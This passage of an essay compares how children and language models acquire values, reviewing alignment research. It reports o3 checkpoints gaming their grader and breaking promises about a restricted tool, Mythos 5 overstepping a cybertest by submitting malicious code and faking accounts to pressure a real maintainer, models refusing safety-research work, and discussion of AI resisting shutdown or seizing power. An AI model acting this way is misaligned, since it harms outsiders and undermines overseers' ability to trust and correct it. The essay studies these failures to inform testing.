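They attribute the small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same side and differed in style. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting answers were preferred, a method called DPO raised the model's support on immigration by 53 points. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. Another method, PPO, changed almost nothing, probably because it penalises the model for moving away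 from its starting point. Preference training can therefore change stances if the data contain a clear contrast and the method allows it.

Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so their results don't show where the models' first stances came from. Neutrality is also hard to interpret, because a model trained on WildChat may have picked up a chatbot's habit of avoiding controversy without any change in how it would act on a decision about immigration.

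### Siding with the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's behaviour looks the same either way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these two approaches in checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training.

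They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The measurement has three steps:

1. Generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. For example, the grader may favour one way of writing a list in code and the leadership another.
2. Train one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
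3. Give both copies the same tasks. The gap is how often a copy writes the list in a given way when the grader favours it, minus how often when the leadership does.

The documents need to include the opposing preference because a model that read only about the grader's preference might assume that users wanted the same thing and change its behaviour to please them.

Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average. Comparisons without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed much less. This fits the model giving the grader more weight as training continues, but doesn't quite rule out that the model always gave the grader some extra weight and training only made it act more readily on whatever the documents taught it. In that case, the gap for the grader would still grow and the others would stay near zero. Measuring how well each checkpoint absorbs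 the documents would help to rule this out.

The clearest result concerns honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives the share of promises broken:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the job | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
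|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it had seen any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. The documents' main effect was to make it honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent figure might have concluded that the model had learned to value honesty.

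Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that they or other researchers had trained towards a known target. It correctly identified which of three models had learned to please users, the grader or the leadership in short programming tasks. The gap was 86 points for a model trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the original model. However, the o3 results come from one run and mostly from coding, and Højmark and colleagues note that the strength of the trend varies from test to test. The results are evidence about how o3 acted during training, before any safety training that might have changed its behaviour.

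### A test for both children and models

None of these studies gives children and checkpoints the same moral test. A study that did could use short stories that vary intention and outcome separately. In one version, Sam wants to knock over Alex's tower and it falls. In the other three, the tower stays up, Sam wants to steady it, or both. Children would rate how naughty Sam was. A model's score could be ln(P("naughty") / P("nice")) after the words "Sam was". The scores below are invented.

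| Story | Judging mainly by outcome | Judging mainly by intention |
|---|---|---|
| Sam wants it to fall, and it falls | 4 | 4 |
| Sam wants it to fall, but it stands | −1 | 3 |
| Sam tries to steady it, but it falls | 3 | −1 |
| Sam tries to steady it, and it stands | −2 | −2 |
| Effect of intention | 1 | 5 |
| Effect of outcome | 5 | 1 |

The effect of intention is the average score when Sam wants the tower to fall minus the average when Sam tries to steady it. The effect of outcome is the average when the tower falls minus the average when it stands. If outcome has the larger effect at early checkpoints and intention has the larger effect at later ones, the model's trajectory resembles the shift in preschoolers.

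Sentence order alone could produce that result. Stories normally end with the outcome, and Michaelov and Arnett found that Pythia models learn to use nearby words before more distant ones. An early checkpoint might therefore give more weight to outcomes because they come last. Half the stories should put the intention last, as in "The tower fell. Sam had been trying to steady it." The stories should also be new, since Piaget's cups appear in many textbooks. Researchers should run the same test on a much simpler network to show what word associations alone can do.

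Tests inside the model could then show which side of the dispute about preschoolers better fits the model. If a probe detects the intention at an early checkpoint, but copying that information from one story into another leaves the score unchanged, the model carries the information without using it in its judgment. It would then resemble a child who understands the accident but answers by the outcome. If the probe doesn't detect the intention until the judgments change, the model would look more like a child who still has to build the concept. Either result would describe only the model's development and would not settle the dispute about children.

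The same stories could test whether the model distinguishes moral rules from conventions. In one version the teacher allows children to knock towers over, and in another the teacher allows them to speak without raising a hand. To test how the model acts, the researcher could let it hand out penalties in a game, much as Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin let children choose which puppet to punish. This test needs checkpoints from post-training, when models learn to carry out tasks. The researcher should also vary what the model believes its grader rewards, because a model might spare Sam only when it expects to be rewarded for it.

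## What a match or mismatch implies for trusting a model's values

Suppose that a model makes past-tense errors on the same verbs as children, at the same point in learning and in the same proportions. Someone might see this as a reason to trust the model with a moral decision that its developers never anticipated. That argument has four steps:

1. The model and children learn past tenses along matching trajectories, so they form past tenses by the same mechanism.
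2. They share a mechanism for past tenses, so they also share one for concepts such as harm and honesty.
3. They share a mechanism for these concepts, so the model judges new cases as people would.
4. The model judges new cases as people would, so it acts on those judgments.

Each step in the inference can fail even if the ones before it hold. Giving children and model checkpoints the same moral test would avoid having to draw conclusions about values from evidence about verbs.

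### How much a match should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the two share a mechanism ÷ its probability if they don't)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance, that a model forms past tenses as children do. The chance of a dip is 0.8 if the model shares the children's mechanism and 0.5 if it doesn't, since even learners with no grammar can produce dips. The chance of an error profile like the children's, with the same verbs and the same kinds of wrong form, is 0.5 if the model shares the mechanism and 0.05 if it doesn't.

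| What the researcher finds | Odds | Probability of a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| A dip | 0.25 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.4 | 29% |
| A dip and the children's error profile | 0.4 × 0.5/0.05 = 4 | 80% |
| A dip but a different error profile | 0.4 × 0.5/0.95 = 0.21 | 17% |
| No dip | 0.25 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.1 | 9% |
| No dip but the children's error profile | 0.1 × 0.5/0.05 = 1 | 50% |

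The error profile affects the probability of a shared mechanism far more than the dip does. That probability starts at 20 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent for a model that makes humanlike errors without a dip, and falls below 20 per cent for a model that shows a dip but doesn't make those errors.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the dip and the error profile are independent once we know whether the mechanism is shared. That is doubtful, because in simple learners rare exceptions have both deeper dips and more errors. If models with a different mechanism that show a dip have a 0.15 chance of the children's error profile, rather than 0.05, the probability that the mechanism is shared falls from 80 to 57 per cent. Training simple networks on the same verbs would give a rough estimate of how often the error profile accompanies a dip.

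The later steps lower the probability further. Suppose the researcher has reached 80 per cent, and the remaining steps have chances of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, each assuming that the earlier steps hold. The chance that the whole argument holds is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 13 per cent, compared with 5 per cent after a bare dip.

The model might also behave well for other reasons, so its chance of behaving well is higher than either figure. If it has a 60 per cent chance of behaving well when the argument fails, its overall chance of doing so is 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.6, or 65 per cent. After a bare dip the overall chance is 62 per cent, and after a missing dip it is 61 per cent. On these numbers, the researcher's trust in the model differs by less than five percentage points between the best and worst evidence about verbs.

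### From verbs to values

The weakest number in that calculation is the 0.3 for the step from verbs to values. It would be higher if one general learning process produced both, as some researchers think.

The best-known version of this view is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In one of their examples, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts come to influence the person's decisions in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such influences shards and think human values consist of them. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, applies the same account to AI models that learn from rewards.

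On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Pope argues that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through a process as close as possible to the human one. He compares this with copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but it misses the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. If nobody knows which features matter, repeating the process that made the painting is more likely to preserve them. Human values also have features that nobody has thought to measure, so Pope prefers to reproduce the process that forms those values.

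He also thinks current AI is already fairly close to that process. Brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, and rewards then steer what they have learned. If he is right, a close match in past-tense learning would be one more sign of a common process, and would also give some evidence about values.

But a common learning process doesn't guarantee a common mechanism. Clock and Pizza networks learned from the same sums but add in different ways. "Prediction plus rewards" is also so general that it would fit many learners with little else in common.

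Shard theory itself gives a reason to expect models and humans to have different values, because it holds that values depend on what the learner gets rewarded for. A child gets a smile from a friend, while a model in reinforcement learning gets a score from a grader. Later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader, roughly as the theory would predict.

The timing of the rewards also differs. Pope points out that a person's reward system works throughout life, whereas developers usually add rewards after pretraining. He cites an experiment that narrowed this gap by using human preferences throughout pretraining. The gap remains for models like Olmo 3, so a past-tense curve from their pretraining can't reflect the rewards they receive later.

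Some doubts concern the theory's account of people. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. Its emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences on what people come to value. For example, someone who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may refuse it at every meal, including kinds of meals where nobody has ever rewarded them for doing so.

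People also start with drives that a language model lacks. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two that its author considers especially important, one that makes a friend's happiness feel good and one that makes a friend's approval feel good. The essay is about a hypothetical future AI whose programmers could build in such drives, but its author doesn't assume that even this AI would behave like a person. Human drives developed their usual effects in people who grew up in a human body and culture, at human speed.

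Other people also keep human behaviour in check. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that the social norms and institutions that constrain people don't constrain AI systems. Part of what looks like a person's good values may therefore come from living among others who would object to bad behaviour.

### From shared concepts to new cases

If a model learned about harm in much the same way as a child, we might expect it to classify new cases of harm as the child would. Some theory and some experimental evidence support this inference.

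To learn what someone values, an AI has to understand the situation in the terms that person uses. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show that systems that infer people's values from their choices can make systematic mistakes about those values if they ignore differences in concepts. They propose inferring a person's concepts and values together.

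In an invented example, Mia is allergic to peanuts, and an AI assistant watches her choose lunch for a month. All the peanut dishes on the menu are Thai. The assistant can sort food by country but has no concept of an allergy, so it concludes that Mia dislikes Thai food and offers her a peanut butter biscuit. Another month of the same menu would only make it more confident. An assistant with the concept of an allergy could at least consider the right explanation.

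Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. But sharing concepts isn't enough, because an assistant could understand exactly what an allergy is and not care whether Mia has a reaction.

The most relevant experiments are by Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They represented each learner's view of the world as a table of how similar it considers different actions, such as stealing sweets. Some tables came from people's judgments and others from language models. The procedure was roughly as follows:

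1. Give the learner one of these tables and keep it fixed.
2. At each of 1,000 steps, offer the learner ten actions picked at random from a list of 50.
3. Let it choose one, and reward it according to how people had rated that action.
4. Count how often it chooses actions that people rated as bad, then test it on actions it hasn't tried.

Learners with more human-like tables chose fewer bad actions while learning, needed less feedback, and did better on new actions. The results held for ten kinds of human value, including honesty and fairness.

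A small calculation shows why. Suppose people have scored two actions, and the learner has to predict their score for a third. In the simplest case that Wynn and colleagues analyse, the prediction is

*c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *d*)

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the known scores, *c* is how similar the new action is to each of the known ones, and *d* is how similar the known ones are to each other. Say that stealing sweets scores −1 and stealing a bicycle −2, and the new action is keeping a lost wallet. A learner with human-like similarities of *c* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5 predicts −1.2. If it sees little connection between keeping a wallet and stealing, with *c* = 0.1, it predicts −0.2 and treats the act as almost harmless. A mistake of the same size about the two known actions, with *d* = 0, gives −1.8, which is closer to the human-like prediction. What matters most is whether the learner connects new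 cases to old ones as people do.

These results support the step from shared concepts to new cases. In a simulated version of the experiment, though, Wynn and colleagues built the most human-like table directly from the moral scores that the learner had to discover, which gave that learner a large head start. The experiments with real judgments avoid this problem. But all the learners were programs designed to seek high ratings from people, so they would use whatever they learned about people's values. The experiments therefore couldn't test whether a model that understands those values also acts on them. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient.

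They also compared finished representations, not how the learners acquired them. A model could develop human-like similarities through an unusual learning process, or learn as children do for a while and end up with different ones.

### From judgment to action

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. In one run, the model instead submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

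According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. That isn't an estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary use, because the test conditions were unusual. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do.

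During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this without any connection to the real internet. They went back to the moment just before the model submitted the code and gave it a summary of its work so far, along with up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the attack.

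With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued attacking or preparing to attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

Other models did this too. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would hurt a real person. The result depends somewhat on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between words and actions.

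On a questionnaire, Mythos 5 would have given roughly the right view of the attack. One explanation for what it did is that it understood the harm but had little motivation to avoid it. Another is that it could recognise the harm when asked but lost sight of it during a long and difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have generalised less well to such tasks than to direct questions, though they didn't have the training details that would show this.

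The model's reasoning fits a third explanation, that it argued itself out of the right conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the answer that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one too. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish the task, though they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect. Motivated reasoning can't explain every attack, because only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model, included any reasoning about harm.

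If training for task completion caused the problem, it arose after the model learned its grammar, so even a perfect match with how children learn past tenses wouldn't have revealed it.

### When being human-like isn't the same as being safe

People also say that something is wrong and then find an excuse to do it, so the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did isn't clearly a difference between the model and people. A model that matched people at every step of the argument would also have inherited the ways people generalise badly.

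*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* favors leaving bloodlust and status-seeking out of an AI, though both are human traits. It also notes that people reliably feel sympathy for their families and not for bacteria, but disagree about cases in between, such as whether to care about the feelings of flies. "As people would judge it" therefore doesn't give a single standard for new cases.

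Honesty raises a harder problem. The author admits that being tempted to lie brings to mind getting caught and feeling ashamed. If human honesty depends on a real chance of getting caught, an AI with the same motives might stop being honest once it became powerful enough to lie safely. The essay also gives the opposite view, that people take pride in being honest even when nobody is watching, and doesn't settle which is right. But people do sometimes behave much worse after gaining unchecked power, and nobody can test how a model would react to great power by giving it that power.

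A mismatch with people can also have ordinary, harmless causes. The model's tokenizer may have hidden the "-ed" ending, or its training text may have presented the verbs in a different order. A model might also learn by a very different mechanism and still reach acceptable judgments. People disagree about whether acceptable judgments are enough, as part of a broader disagreement about how strange an AI's motives can safely be.

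Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods give AIs a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn high rewards in training. They say the world such an AI would most want would be worthless to us, and that a superintelligent AI could bring it about. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was then about to join Anthropic, accepts much of this for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can. He thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely.

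To avoid disaster, an AI mainly needs to reject certain actions, such as deceiving its developers or seizing power, in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier. Slight changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it when no person would, but the classifier can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Similarly, an AI's idea of honesty could differ from ours in odd cases without leading to disaster.

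Some useful traits would make an AI less human. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. Developers want to be able to shut a model down or change its values, so a model that resisted this the way a person would resist death or brainwashing could be dangerous.

Carlsmith does see risks in such strangeness. The more alien an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new case. An AI with some long-term goals might also find a harmful strategy that its list of forbidden actions doesn't cover. Strange drives might keep an AI smarter than humans from seeking power, but relying on them seems to him extremely dangerous. In another essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he stresses that he does want AIs to resemble us in one area, philosophy.

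Rane and colleagues' claim that shared concepts come first seems to conflict with this because the two sides have different tasks in mind. An assistant needs many of Mia's concepts to work out what she wants, but fewer if it only has to refuse dangerous actions. It still needs some for that. Mythos 5, for example, had to recognise that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and to keep treating this as a reason to stop.

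Carlsmith also explains why having the concept of honesty might help. Pretraining on human text gives a model this concept before anyone trains it to be honest, so later training can build on it. Natural selection couldn't build on a concept of genetic fitness in people, because they had none until recently. But Carlsmith grants that a model can have the concept of honesty without being motivated to be honest, and the AISI experiments show how much a model's actions can differ from its answers.

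### What direct tests add

Researchers can put a model in a new situation and see what it does, rather than infer its behaviour from how it learned. This tests the argument's conclusion without relying on its earlier steps. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated security challenges, each of which gave the model an opportunity to attack someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
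|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

A learning curve couldn't have provided these numbers, but they still need interpreting, including the two zeros. When GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether this suspicion made them behave better. The 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of its runs it said that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

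A model that never fails in testing may also still fail on rare occasions. If a model fails in 1 per cent of cases, the chance that it gets through 300 independent runs without failing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Opus 5.5's runs weren't fully independent, because they were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If the repeats added no information, even a failure rate of 3 per cent would be hard to rule out. These limits on the failure rate apply only to situations similar to those tested.

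Direct tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety-related work. Those refusals could slow the research even if the models meant well.

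Research on mechanisms is most useful here for choosing which cases to test. Once we know how Ben adds, we know to try sums with long carries. If a model turned out to judge harm by unpleasant words, researchers should try harmful requests in cheerful language. Each test should also have two versions, one that asks the model for its judgment and one that gives it a long task that would be harder to finish if it acted on that judgment.

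Where the two versions disagree, activation patching could help explain why. Researchers would locate the activation that represents "this person is real" when the model answers correctly, then copy it into a run in which the model is about to attack. If the attack stops, the model's processing had probably lost that information or its reasoning had overridden it. If the information persists and the model still attacks, the more likely problem is that the model gives the harm too little weight.
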